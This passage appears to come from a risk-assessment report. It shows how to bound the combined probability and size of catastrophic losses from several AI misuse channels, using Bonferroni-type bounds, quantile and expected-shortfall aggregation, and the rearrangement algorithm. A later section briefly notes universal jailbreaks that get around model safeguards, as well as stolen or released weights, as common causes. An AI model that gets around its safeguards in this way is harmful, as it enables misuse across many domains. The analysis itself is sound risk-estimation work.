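Every value between the lowest and the highest is also possible. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) includes this property in its definition of sharp bounds. If one joint distribution gives 2% and another gives 2.5%, choosing between them with a coin toss each year gives 2.25% without changing any channel's probability. The program therefore produces a range and no reason to prefer the middle of it.

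Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, show that when only the probabilities of n events are fixed, a worst case needs at most n + 1 combinations of events with non-zero probability. The solution above uses four of the eight possible combinations, so an analyst can easily list them and ask whether anything could plausibly cause them. In this solution, B and C each occur only with A, and never with each other. A common cause might explain why they occur only with A, but probably not why they never occur together, so the true figure is likely to be below 1.5%. However, 1.5% remains the ceiling until an analyst adds that judgement to the calculation as a constraint.

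The number of unknowns doubles with each added channel, from 1,024 for ten channels to about a billion for thirty. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the sharp range for "at least one" is NP-hard even when the known probabilities concern only single events and pairs, so a fast general method is unlikely. This matters little for an analyst with a handful of channels. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents a ready-made function, inferP(), that computes these bounds. It accepts inequalities as well as exact probabilities, so an analyst can enter "A's probability is at most 3%".

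### What pair probabilities add

Suppose an analyst learns that catastrophes in A and B coincide in 0.6% of years. At least one of the two then happens in 2% + 1% − 0.6% = 2.4% of years, and C can add anything from 0% to 0.5%. This one figure narrows both ranges considerably, and two more pair probabilities narrow them further:

| What the analyst knows | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|
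| The three separate probabilities | 2% to 3.5% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Also that A and B coincide in 0.6% of years | 2.4% to 2.9% | 0.6% to 1.1% |
| Also that A and C coincide in 0.3%, and B and C in 0.2% | 2.4% to 2.6% | 0.7% to 1.1% |

When all three pairwise probabilities are known, only the probability t that all three catastrophes happen is unknown. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 3.5% − 1.1% + t, and the probability of at least two is 1.1% − 2t. Letting t range from 0% to 0.2% gives the last row.

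Two general inequalities do the same for any number of channels without a linear program. Carlo Bonferroni's lower bound subtracts every pair probability from the sum of the separate ones:

P(at least one) ≥ Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that catastrophes i and j both happen. In the example it gives 3.5% − 1.1% = 2.4%, which is sharp. In general it isn't. If three catastrophes of 1% each always coincided, it would give 3% − 3% = 0%, though one of them alone already guarantees 1%.

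For the upper bound, draw the channels as dots and connect them with lines so that every dot can be reached from every other and no lines form a loop. Mathematicians call this a spanning tree. David Hunter showed in 1976, and Keith Worsley rediscovered in 1982, that

P(at least one) ≤ Σ pᵢ − (sum of pᵢⱼ over the lines of the tree).

The inequality holds because the tree has no loops. In a year with m catastrophes, where m is at least 1, at most m − 1 of the tree's lines can therefore connect two affected channels. The number of catastrophes minus the number of such lines is then at least 1. In a year without catastrophes, this difference is 0. Averaging it over all years gives the inequality. The tree with the highest total pair probability, here the one with lines A–B and A–C, gives the lowest ceiling, 3.5% − 0.9% = 2.6%.

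An analyst who knows the joint probabilities of only some pairs can set the rest to zero in Hunter and Worsley's inequality, and the upper bound still holds. Leaving a pair out of Bonferroni's lower bound could make it false, because subtracting too little can raise the bound above the true probability.

Ten channels have 45 pairs, and an analyst may know only the sum of the pair probabilities, which is the average number of coinciding pairs per year. *Sharp Bounds on Probabilities Using Linear Programming* uses totals of this kind to derive sharp bounds on the probability of exactly r or at least r events. The linear program's only unknowns are the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, … catastrophes, so ten channels have 11 unknowns instead of 1,024, but using only totals loses some information. If the analyst knew only that the three pair probabilities in the example add up to 1.1%, the range for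 at least one catastrophe would be 2.4% to about 2.8%, and the range for at least two would be about 0.4% to 1.1%.

A yearly count of catastrophes that doesn't record which ones happened can hide dependence completely. Fréchet gave an example of two events that have probabilities 3/8 and 5/8 and both happen with probability 1/4. The chances of zero, one and two events are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same as for the number of heads in two independent tosses of a fair coin. Yet the events are dependent, because if they were independent, both would happen with probability 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, which is slightly less than 1/4.

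### The steps of one attack

An attack with six steps succeeds only if every step does, so the bounds for "all" apply within a single channel. They matter when the step probabilities are not conditional on earlier success, because the product of those probabilities may not equal the attack's probability of success. Anterola and colleagues' step probabilities are conditional, so their product is exact.

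Evaluators can easily produce unconditional probabilities by accident if they test each step separately and start every participant with the earlier steps already done. The results are then averages over everybody, including people who would never have reached that step in a real attempt. If all six averages are 10%, multiplying them gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But the upper bound for "all" is the smallest of the six, which is 10%, or 100,000 times the product. This worst case occurs if the same tenth of attackers pass every step and everyone else fails every step.

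Much weaker dependence can also make the product badly wrong. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each step with probability 70%, while the others pass each with probability 3⅓%. The average is again 10% at every step, and within each group the steps are independent. The overall success rate is about 0.1 × 0.7⁶ = 1.2%, nearly 12,000 times the product of the averages. The product is too low because almost all attackers who reach the sixth step are skilled, so their chance of passing it is close to 70% rather than the average of 10%.

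The product also depends on how finely a modeller divides the attack. Each added step with an average success probability of 10% makes the product ten times smaller, while the dependence-free ceiling falls only if the new step is harder than every earlier one. A modeller who splits one obstacle into three steps and multiplies their averages may report a much lower risk for the same attack.

Conditional probabilities for only some of the steps can lower the ceiling. Suppose the first three 10% figures are conditional on earlier success and the last three are plain averages. The first three steps then all succeed with probability exactly 0.1%. Côté and Wang show that the ceiling for two such groups together is the lower of their separate ceilings, which here are 0.1% and 10%. The whole attack therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.1%, a hundredth of the earlier ceiling.

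Dependence matters much less when steps usually succeed. If six steps each have an average success rate of 95%, the chance that all six succeed is 73.5% if they are independent, and between 70% and 95% whatever their dependence. The lower bound is 1 minus the union bound on failure, or 1 − 6 × 5%.

### Alternative routes

If an attacker can complete a step in several ways, the step succeeds when at least one of them works, so the bounds for "at least one" apply. Suppose an attacker could enter a network with a stolen password, which works with probability 8%, or through a software flaw, which works with probability 5%. The probability of entry is between 8% and 13%, and it would be 12.6% if the two methods were independent. If the rest of the attack succeeds in 10% of the cases where the attacker gets in, the whole attack succeeds with probability between 0.8% and 1.3%. If the 10% is instead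 an average over all cases, whether or not the attacker gets in, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is between 0% and 10%.

Repeated attempts are also alternatives, so if 20 groups each attempt the six-step attack, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most 20 times one group's probability. That bound is 0.002% if one group's probability is the product of one in a million, but an uninformative 200% if we use the dependence-free ceiling of 10%. A loose bound on the steps can therefore make the bound on a whole year useless, and in that case conditional step probabilities are probably the most valuable thing an analyst could obtain.

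Applying the "and" and "or" rules one after another always gives a valid ceiling. The ceiling is sharp if each event appears only once in the description of the attack, but it can be higher than necessary if an event is repeated. Suppose an attacker must break into a network and then either encrypt the files or steal them, and each action has an average success rate of 10%. Treating "break in and encrypt" and "break in and steal" as separate routes gives a ceiling of 10% + 10% = 20%, even though every successful attack requires the break-in, which succeeds only 10% of the time. Writing the attack as "break in, and then encrypt or steal" removes the repetition and gives a ceiling of 10%.

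Some descriptions cannot be rewritten so that each channel appears only once. For example, "at least two of A, B and C" means "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", where each channel appears twice. In the running example, the rules give an upper bound of 1% + 0.5% + 0.5% = 2% for this event, while the linear program gives 1.5%.

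## The probability that total loss passes a limit

The linear program can also bound the probability that total loss passes a limit, if the size of every catastrophe is known. Suppose a catastrophe costs $2 billion in A, $2 billion in B and $4 billion in C, and the year's limit is $3 billion. The total passes the limit if C has a catastrophe or if A and B both do. With the same probabilities as before (2%, 1% and 0.5%), this happens in 0.52% of years under independence and in 1% of years under perfect positive dependence. The sharp ceiling is 1.5%, reached only when every catastrophe in B happens in the same year as one in A, and every catastrophe in C happens in a year without one in B.

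Most losses vary in size, however, so each channel has a distribution of losses instead of a single probability. A bound on the total must then hold for every way losses of different sizes can coincide.

### Quantiles and expected shortfall

The quantile of a loss X at level α is the smallest amount that X stays at or below with probability at least α:

Q_α(X) = min {x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α}.

The 99% quantile of X is an amount that X exceeds in at most 1% of years. Let T be the total loss and L a limit. The probability that T exceeds L is at most 1 − α exactly when Q_α(T) ≤ L, so an upper bound on the total's quantile also gives a bound on the probability of passing a limit.

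A quantile carries no information about the losses beyond it. If a channel's worst 1% of years cost $100 billion each instead of $1.1 billion each, its 99% quantile might not change at all. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of years, does take those losses into account. It is the average of all the quantiles from α upwards:

ES_α(X) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ Q_u(X) du, with u running from α to 1.

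Since every quantile in this average is at least Q_α(X), the expected shortfall is too.

If a channel causes a $1 billion loss in 0.9% of years and no loss in the others, its 99% quantile is zero, because 99.1% of years have no loss. The worst 1% of years consists of the 0.9% with a loss and 0.1% without one, so the channel's 99% expected shortfall is $0.9 billion.

### Why adding quantiles is unsafe

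Suppose two channels both have this distribution. Their 99% quantiles add up to zero, which suggests that the total stays at zero in 99% of years. Whether it does depends on how the losses coincide:

| How the losses are related | Years with any loss | 99% quantile of the total | 99.5% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 1.8% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Independent | 1.79% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
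| Always in the same year | 0.9% | $0 | $2 billion |

Perfect positive dependence gives the table's lowest 99% quantile but its highest 99.5% quantile. It puts both losses into the same few years, which makes those years worse but leaves more years without loss. So no single joint distribution is the worst case for every limit.

Under perfect positive dependence, the quantile of a total equals the sum of the separate quantiles, so adding quantiles assumes that all channels rise and fall together. The example shows that the true quantile can be above this sum, so this is not the most cautious assumption, though it is easily mistaken for it. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) reported that banks often used the sum as an upper bound on losses from operational failures, then deducted 10% to 30% because they did not expect everything to go wrong at once.

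### The sharp bound for two channels

Let X and Y be two losses, and choose any amount u. If X is at most u and Y is at most s − u, their total is at most s. The total can therefore exceed s only if X exceeds u or Y exceeds s − u, and by the union bound

P(X + Y > s) ≤ P(X > u) + P(Y > s − u).

This holds for every u, so the analyst can use whichever u gives the lowest ceiling. The same rule works for quantiles. To bound the total's 99% quantile, the analyst can split the permitted 1% between the two channels in any proportion, for instance as 0.2% and 0.8%, and add the first channel's 99.8% quantile to the second's 99.2% quantile.

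The best split gives a sharp bound. G. D. Makarov proved this in 1981, and Ludger Rüschendorf proved it independently in 1982. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (Lux and Papapantoleon, 2016) gives the general formula, including the matching lower bound.

Suppose both losses, measured in units of $100 million, have the tail P(X > x) = (1 + x)⁻². Each loss averages 1 unit and has a 99% quantile of 9 units, because (1 + 9)⁻² = 1%. The two quantiles add up to 18 units.

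For the sharp bound, the best choice is u = s/2. Any other choice lowers one of the two probabilities by less than it raises the other, because the tail falls steeply at first and then flattens. Setting the ceiling equal to 1% gives

2(1 + s/2)⁻² = 0.01, so s = 2(√200 − 1) ≈ 26.3.

An uneven split of 0.2% and 0.8% would give 21.4 + 10.2 = 31.5, which is valid but too high.

A joint distribution that attains 26.3 puts both channels' worst 1% of years into the same years, but pairs the losses in opposite order within them, so the largest X occurs with the smallest Y in that group, and vice versa. For example, a loss of 19 in one channel accompanies a loss of about 10.5 in the other. The lowest total in the group is 26.3, when both losses are about 13.1. Under perfect positive dependence, the same years also contain both channels' worst losses, but the totals are uneven, starting at 18 and rising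 without limit. Opposite pairing raises the quantile by moving some of the loss from the years with the highest totals to those with the lowest totals in the group.

*A Duality Approach to the Worst Case Value at Risk* (Franke and Stolz, 2009) describes the search for a worst case as a transport problem, in which each joint distribution is a plan for moving one channel's probabilities onto the other's. An analyst can therefore bound the worst case from both sides. The quantile under any joint distribution is a lower bound, and any valid choice of u gives an upper bound. In the example both bounds are 26.3, so that is the worst case.

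### Why summed expected shortfalls are always a ceiling

Expected shortfall gives a bound that works for any number of channels and needs no search over splits. Let W be the worst 1 − α share of years for the total T. If several years tie at the boundary, it does not matter which of them W includes. Then

Q_α(T) ≤ ES_α(T)

= E[X₁ | W] + … + E[Xₙ | W]

≤ ES_α(X₁) + … + ES_α(Xₙ).

The first line holds because expected shortfall is never below the quantile. The second holds because averages add, however the channels depend on each other. The third holds because W has the same probability as channel i's own worst 1 − α share of years, and no group of years with that probability can have a higher average loss in channel i than those worst years.

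In the example with two $1 billion losses, the expected shortfalls add up to $1.8 billion, which is above the highest possible 99% quantile of the total, $1 billion. For the two losses with tail (1 + x)⁻², each 99% expected shortfall is 2 × 9 + 1 = 19, so the 99% quantile of the total is at most 38.

| | 99% quantile of the total | Probability that the total exceeds 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 14.1 | 0.62% |
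| Perfect positive dependence | 18 | 1% |
| Sharp worst case | 26.3 | 2% |
| Ceiling from summed expected shortfalls | 38 | 4% |
| Ceiling from Markov's inequality | 200 | 11% |

The analyst gets the 4% in the last column by finding the share of worst years at which the two expected shortfalls add up to 18. For this pair of losses, the resulting upper bound on the probability is always twice the sharp bound, but 4% is still much tighter than the 11% from Markov's inequality.

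If the channels all have their worst years together, the total's expected shortfall equals the sum of the channels' expected shortfalls. That sum is therefore a sharp bound on the total's expected shortfall, though it is usually too high as a bound on the total's quantile. Knowing that the channels are almost unrelated in general may not lower the bound. De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024), in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation Under Dependence Uncertainty*, proved that losses with arbitrarily small positive dependence can look independent up to some threshold and then rise together perfectly beyond it.

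### Three or more channels

Splitting the permitted probability works for any number of channels. If u₁ + … + uₙ = s, the total can exceed s only if some Xᵢ exceeds its uᵢ, so P(T > s) ≤ P(X₁ > u₁) + … + P(Xₙ > uₙ). With three or more channels, however, even the best split may not give a sharp bound.

Losses spread evenly between zero and a maximum show the gap. For these, Côté and Wang derived an exact formula. Let m₁, …, mₙ be the maximum losses. The highest probability that the total comes within r of its largest possible value is r divided by whichever is greater, the largest mᵢ or half the sum of all the mᵢ. (If the result is above 1, the probability is 1.)

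If three channels have evenly spread losses of up to $1 billion each, the total can reach $2.7 billion in at most 20% of years, because r is $0.3 billion and half the sum of the maximums is $1.5 billion. Adding the expected shortfalls gives this exact figure, while the best split gives a looser bound of 30%. For evenly spread losses, the expected-shortfall bound is exact unless one channel's maximum is larger than all the others' combined.

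The dual bound improves on splitting for other distributions. It uses a weight for each loss, as in the linear program, but the weight depends on the size of the loss. Choose an amount t below s/n and let b = s − (n − 1)t. A loss of t or less has weight 0, a loss of b or more has weight 1, and in between the weight rises in a straight line:

w(x) = (x − t) / (s − nt), for x between t and b.

Whenever the total reaches s, the weights add up to at least 1. If some loss is at least b, its weight alone is 1. If every loss is below b, the weights add up to at least (T − nt) / (s − nt), which is at least 1 because T is at least s. The probability that T reaches s is therefore at most the sum of the average weights. If all n channels have the same distribution, this gives

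P(T ≥ s) ≤ (n / (s − nt)) ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from t to b.

The dual bound, D(s), is the lowest value of the right-hand side over all t below s/n. The inequality holds for any distribution, but sharpness requires more. Embrechts and colleagues give the conditions:

- All channels have the same continuous distribution.
- From some point in the tail onwards, the density decreases, so that larger losses are always less likely than smaller ones.
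- The limit s is high enough that some t below s/n satisfies D(s) = P(X > t) + (n − 1)P(X > b), and the quantile at level 1 − D(s) is no greater than t.

Many standard loss models satisfy the condition on the density, including the one with tail (1 + x)⁻². For that tail the integral has a simple form. The right-hand side becomes n / ((1 + t)(1 + b)), and minimising it over t gives

D(s) = 4n(n − 1) / (s + n)².

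The worst-case quantile at level α is therefore √(4n(n − 1) / (1 − α)) − n. For three channels at the 99% level, it is √2,400 − 3, or about 46.0, compared with 27 for the sum of the quantiles and 57 for the sum of the expected shortfalls.

The worst case for three channels again involves losses that offset one another. In 0.5% of years, exactly one channel's loss exceeds 23.5, and the other two losses are each between 9 and 11.2. In another 0.5% of years, all three losses are between 11.2 and 23.5 and add up to exactly 46.0. There is no obvious mechanism that would make attackers in three channels cause a constant total, so the true quantile is probably lower. But the analyst cannot rule out this worst case without evidence about dependence.

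If the channels have different distributions, the analyst can choose a separate tᵢ for each. Let v = s − (t₁ + … + tₙ), which must be positive, and let each weight rise from 0 at tᵢ to 1 at tᵢ + v. The same argument gives a valid ceiling:

P(T ≥ s) ≤ (1/v) Σᵢ ∫ P(Xᵢ > x) dx, with x running from tᵢ to tᵢ + v.

Any choice of the tᵢ gives a valid ceiling. With three or four channels, a computer can search a grid of values for the best tᵢ, but finding them becomes difficult with many channels.

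### Published comparisons

Embrechts and colleagues calculated 99.9% quantiles for totals of 8 and 56 losses, each with the tail (1 + x)⁻². The formula above reproduces their worst-case figures of 465 and 3,454, and direct calculation reproduces their other figures in the table. This report adds the row for splitting.

| 99.9% quantile of the total | 8 channels | 56 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 31 | 53 |
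| Sum of separate quantiles | 245 | 1,715 |
| Sharp worst case | 465 | 3,454 |
| Ceiling from summed expected shortfalls | 498 | 3,486 |
| Ceiling from splitting the 0.1% equally | 708 | 13,196 |

The highest possible quantile of total loss is 15 times the lowest with eight channels and 65 times the lowest with 56. In both cases, adding the separate quantiles can understate the total by about half.

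The expected-shortfall ceiling is 7% too high with eight channels but only 0.9% too high with 56. Rüschendorf and Giovanni Puccetti observed that the gap shrinks in this way under general conditions. For channels with the same distribution, the ratio of the ceiling to the worst-case quantile approaches 1 as the number of channels grows, as long as the expected shortfall is finite and not zero. With many channels, the totals in the worst years can be almost equal, so the lowest of them is close to their average. The bound from splitting becomes less accurate as channels are added, going from sharp with two channels to almost four times too high with 56.

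Misuse channels are unlikely to share a distribution, so a second comparison is more relevant. It combines three different losses: one with the tail (1 + x)⁻², one exponential with mean 1, and one lognormal, whose logarithm follows a standard normal distribution. Their 99.9% quantiles add up to 60, the worst case is 77, and the expected shortfalls add up to 100. The best split gives a lower ceiling of about 79, so the simpler method can be better for a few dissimilar channels. An analyst can compute both ceilings and use the lower.

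### The rearrangement algorithm

Puccetti and Rüschendorf devised the rearrangement algorithm, a numerical method for channels with different distributions. Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf developed it in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (2013) to compute bounds on the quantiles of totals with many components.

For a 99% quantile, the rearrangement algorithm divides each channel's worst 1% of years into N equally likely parts and lists a loss for each part in a column. With the columns side by side, each row contains losses that occur together. Reordering a column changes which losses coincide but not their sizes or probabilities, so every ordering represents a permitted joint distribution. In these years, the total is at least the smallest row sum, so that sum is the total's 99% quantile, up to rounding. The algorithm reorders the columns to make the smallest row sum as large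 as possible.

Suppose there are three channels, each with a column containing 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm starts by shuffling the values in each column. It then takes each column in turn and reorders it so that its largest value is in the row where the other columns have the smallest sum.

| Arrangement | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Smallest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns aligned | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 |
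| One possible shuffle | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 4 |
| First column reordered | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 6 |

After the shuffle, the second and third columns add up to 3, 5 and 4 in rows 1, 2 and 3. The first column's 3 therefore goes to row 1, its 1 to row 2 and its 2 to row 3. The second and third columns are each already in the opposite order to the sum of the other two columns, so the algorithm stops.

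A smallest sum of 6 is the best possible. The nine numbers add up to 18, so the three row sums average 6 in every ordering, and the smallest cannot exceed that average. This average is the expected-shortfall ceiling again, because it equals the sum of the columns' averages, which are the channels' expected shortfalls. Aligned columns, which represent perfect positive dependence, have a smallest sum of only 3.

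The starting order can affect the result. If the algorithm starts from the aligned columns, it reverses the first one, and the row sums become 5, 6 and 7. For either of the other two columns, the rest of each row now adds up to 4. Because of this tie, any order of that column satisfies the rule, and a program that does not reorder tied rows stops with a smallest row sum of 5.

*Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues, 2015) describes shuffling as a way to make such failures less likely. The *Sample code for computing the figures in Table 4* of the 2013 paper, which uses 100,000 rows and eight columns, also includes shuffling, but according to its notes this step is unnecessary and slow. Ties are probably less of a problem with so many rows, but running the program from several starting orders is an easy check.

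For continuous losses, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the level α, the number of rows N and a tolerance for stopping.
2. Build one table in which each loss is the lowest in its part of the tail, and another in which it is the highest. If the highest loss is infinite, replace it with a quantile from inside the same part.
3. Shuffle every column in both tables.
4. In each table, reorder the columns in turn until the smallest row sum changes by no more than the tolerance.
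5. Report both smallest sums. If they are far apart, increase N and start again.

Trying every arrangement would be infeasible. Hofert and colleagues calculate that ten channels with only 20 rows have about 10¹⁶⁵ possible arrangements. In their tests on 20 channels, the algorithm rarely needed more than ten passes through the columns. But it does not always find the best arrangement, and no known fast method always does.

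If the algorithm misses the best arrangement, its estimate of the worst case is too low, which is dangerous for anyone setting a limit. The second table does not fully solve this, because nobody has proved that its result is always at least as high as the true worst case. A guaranteed ceiling has to come from splitting, the dual bound or expected shortfall. The algorithm can still show how far such a ceiling could be above the true worst case.

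*The Rearrangement Algorithm*, a documentation page for the aggregate software, gives an example with three lognormal losses that each have a mean of 10 and have standard deviations of 10, 20 and 30. Their 99% quantiles add up to 242.5, but the algorithm finds an arrangement in which the 99% quantile of the total loss is 352.8, or 45% higher. The expected shortfalls add up to about 422, so the worst-case quantile is between about 353 and 422. The lower figure is approximate because the example uses only 40 rows.

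Hofert and colleagues found typographical errors in published formulas for the highest and lowest quantiles, and showed that a standard software setting can produce wrong values without warning. Anyone using software to compute these quantiles should first test it on a case with a known answer, such as the 465 for eight channels.

The theory is still incomplete. In November 2026, Côté and Wang described computing the worst-case quantile as a difficult question in its own right, and most of the results they cite concern weighted or unweighted sums of losses. Total harm is harder to bound when the channels make each other's harms worse, because the total is then not a plain sum.

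### Very heavy tails

The gap between summed quantiles and the worst case depends strongly on how quickly large losses become rare. For tails of the form P(X > x) = (1 + x)^(−θ), a smaller exponent θ means a heavier tail. Embrechts and colleagues associate exponents of 3 to 5 with market returns and 0.5 to 1 with catastrophe insurance. Estimates for banks' operational losses cover this whole range and more.

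They also calculated how large one channel's expected shortfall is compared with its quantile:

| Loss distribution | Expected shortfall ÷ quantile at 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| θ = 4 | 1.49 | 1.41 |
| θ = 3 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| θ = 2 | 2.11 | 2.03 |
| θ = 1.5 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| θ = 1.1 | 11.15 | 11.02 |

With many identical channels, the worst-case quantile of total loss approaches the sum of the channels' expected shortfalls. Adding the channels' quantiles can then understate the total by roughly the ratios in the table. For an exponential distribution, this ratio approaches 1 at very high quantile levels. For θ = 1.1, it stays near 11, so a small error in estimating the tail exponent θ can matter more than any assumption about dependence.

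When θ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. No average exists for Markov's inequality to use, and expected shortfall is infinite as well, so both ceilings become useless. Quantiles remain finite, and so do the ceilings from splitting and from the dual bound, which only integrates over a limited range of losses. For two identical channels, the 99% quantile of the total is:

| Exponent | Independence | Perfect positive dependence | Sharp worst case | Summed expected shortfalls |
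|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 14.1 | 18 | 26.3 | 38 |
| θ = 1 | 203 | 198 | 398 | Infinite |
| θ = ½ | 39,997 | 19,998 | 79,998 | Infinite |

For θ = 2, independence gives a lower quantile than perfect positive dependence because two independent losses are seldom both large. This is the usual benefit of diversification. The benefit disappears for θ = 1, and for θ = ½ independence doubles the quantile. With tails this heavy, the largest loss nearly determines the total, and two independent channels give two chances of an extreme loss.

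For θ = 1 this is true at every limit. Direct integration gives

P(X + Y > s) = 2/(s + 2) + 2 ln(s + 1)/(s + 2)² under independence,

P(X + Y > s) = 2/(s + 2) under perfect positive dependence.

The extra term is positive for every s above zero, so the independent channels are always more likely to pass the limit. An analyst who assumes perfect positive dependence as a precaution would understate this risk at any limit.

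If the means are finite, independence cannot be worse at every limit. The expected total is then the same whether or not the losses are independent, and it equals the area under the curve of P(X + Y > s). If the curve for independent losses lay above the other at every limit, the two areas would differ. Independence can still be worse at some limits, as the two $1 billion losses showed, but it must then be better at others.

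Actual harm cannot be infinite, because people and property are finite. Capping losses makes every mean finite, but if the tail is heavy enough, the mean depends mostly on the cap. For θ = ½, a cap of 1 million units gives a mean of 1,998, while a cap of 100 million gives 19,998. Analysts rarely have evidence to choose between such caps, yet the choice changes the expected loss tenfold. Expected shortfall also depends heavily on the cap, but the 99% quantile is 9,999 in both cases.

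A quantile from a heavy tail can therefore be easier to estimate than an average, but bounds on the total's quantile widen quickly as channels are added. Hofert and colleagues give a ceiling that needs no finite mean and allows the channels to have different distributions. For the total's 99% quantile, the ceiling is n times the largest of the n channels' quantiles at level 1 − 0.01/n, which divides the permitted 1% equally among the channels. For ten identical channels, this ceiling is about ten times the sum of their 99% quantiles if θ = 1, and about 100 times the sum if θ = ½.

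## Shared causes, switching attackers and partial knowledge of dependence

Bounds that hold for every joint distribution become very wide when there are many channels. For 648 losses that each exceed x with probability (1 + x)⁻², *Risk bounds and partial dependence information* (2016) gives a range of 530 to 12,302 for the 99% quantile of the total. Perfect positive dependence gives 5,832. The lower bound follows from the same reasoning as the expected-shortfall ceiling. Each loss averages 1 overall and 19 in its worst 1% of years, so it averages about 0.818 in the other 99%, and the total's 99% quantile is at least 648 times that.

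Only evidence about how the channels are linked can narrow such a range.

### Events that raise several risks at once

A model's general capability is the broadest common cause. Skill at planning, programming and reading technical papers is useful in more than one channel, so a large jump in capability probably raises several risks together. A safeguard failure can also raise several risks at once. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding "universal jailbreaks", which get around safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. A developer can weaken this dependence by protecting each domain with a separate filter, provided the filters don't fail in the same way.

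Users can remove a model's safeguards for every channel if its weights are stolen or if the developer publishes them in an open-weight release. Nobody can recall the copies, so the effect lasts for years. Unlike a theft, a release is planned, so the developer can test for its consequences first. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions for misuse in biology and in cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and reported that neither reached its threshold for high capability. The biology and cybersecurity risks still depended on the same decision to publish.

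The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face illustrates another possible link, because one company's containment failure reached a service that many other developers rely on.

This evidence makes common causes plausible, but to include them in a calculation, an analyst needs to know how likely each cause is and how much it raises the risk in each channel. An event makes the channels dependent only while the analyst is uncertain whether it will happen. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, the effect of the release belongs in every channel's marginal distribution, and the release no longer makes the channels dependent.

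### Attackers who switch channels

When attackers switch channels, harm can rise in one as it falls in another, which works against the effect of common causes. In a 1993 study of terrorism, economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. There seems to be much less public evidence of attackers switching between AI misuse channels.

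If each channel's probability of catastrophe is fixed, switching makes catastrophes in both channels rarer but brings the probability of at least one closer to the union bound, which is the sum of the channels' probabilities. But those probabilities may change. In a hypothetical example, 20 groups each make one attempt a year in channel A, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per attempt, and another 20 each make one in channel B, with a 0.05% chance. The annual probabilities are about 2% and 1%, so the union bound is about 3%. A new safeguard then cuts the chance per attempt in A to 0.01%.

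| What the groups do | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where they are | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| All move to B | 0% | 2% | 2% |

An analyst who updates only the marginal for A will report a ceiling of 1.2%. If the groups move, that ceiling is too low because one of the inputs to the union bound is out of date, though the bound itself is still valid.

A ceiling that allows for switching needs the total number of attempts instead of the number in each channel. If there are m attempts in all, and an attempt in channel i causes a catastrophe with probability at most qᵢ, then

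P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ m × max(qᵢ),

however attackers divide themselves among the channels. In the example, this gives 40 × 0.05% = 2%. The analyst must still be confident that the safeguard does not attract new attackers and that newcomers to B succeed no more often than the groups already there.

How much switching a bound should allow for depends on the channels. A group that extorts hospitals could probably learn to extort schools. It is much less likely to take up biological weapons, which require different skills and serve different motives. Assuming that every attacker can enter every channel gives a safe upper bound, but it may be higher than necessary.

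### Conditioning on a shared cause

When an analyst can name a common cause, the natural approach is to estimate each channel twice, once for years when the cause occurs and once for years when it doesn't. Suppose a serious safeguard failure has a 10% chance of happening in a year:

| | Failure (10% of years) | No failure (90% of years) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in A | 15% | 0.556% | 2% |
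| Catastrophe in B | 8% | 0.222% | 1% |
| Both, if independent in each kind of year | 1.2% | 0.0012% | 0.12% |
| Sum of A and B | 23% | 0.778% | 3% |

The last column is the weighted average of the other two. For A, it is 10% × 15% + 90% × 0.556% = 2%.

The third row assumes conditional independence: once we know whether the safeguard failed, learning of a catastrophe in A doesn't change the probability of one in B. Both catastrophes then happen in 0.12% of years. That is six times the 0.02% (2% × 1%) expected under full independence, while the maximum under any form of dependence is 1%. About 99% of the double catastrophes occur in years when the safeguard fails.

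A short formula shows where the difference comes from. Let q be the probability of the cause, a₁ and a₀ the probabilities of a catastrophe in A with and without it, and b₁ and b₀ the same for B. Under conditional independence,

P(A and B) = P(A) P(B) + q(1 − q)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀).

The second term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 14.44% × 7.78%, or about 0.10%. It is zero if q is 0 or 1, because there is then no uncertainty about the cause, or if the cause affects only one channel. It is negative if the cause raises one risk and lowers the other.

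Conditioning on the kind of year improves the summed bound on "at least one" only if a conditional sum exceeds 100%, since the analyst can then replace that sum with 100%. Here the conditional sums are 23% and 0.778%, so the bound does not change. Their weighted average is 10% × 23% + 90% × 0.778% = 3%, which equals the sum of the marginals because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

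For example, the marginal probabilities could stay at 2% for A and 1% for B, while the shared cause has a probability of 1% and raises them to 80% and 60% when it occurs. Those conditional probabilities sum to 140%, so both catastrophes must happen in at least 40% of the years with the cause. The upper bound on the probability of at least one catastrophe falls from 3% to 2.6%, and the lower bound on the probability of both rises from 0% to 0.4%. Few estimates of misuse are likely to give conditional probabilities this high, even after a safeguard failure.

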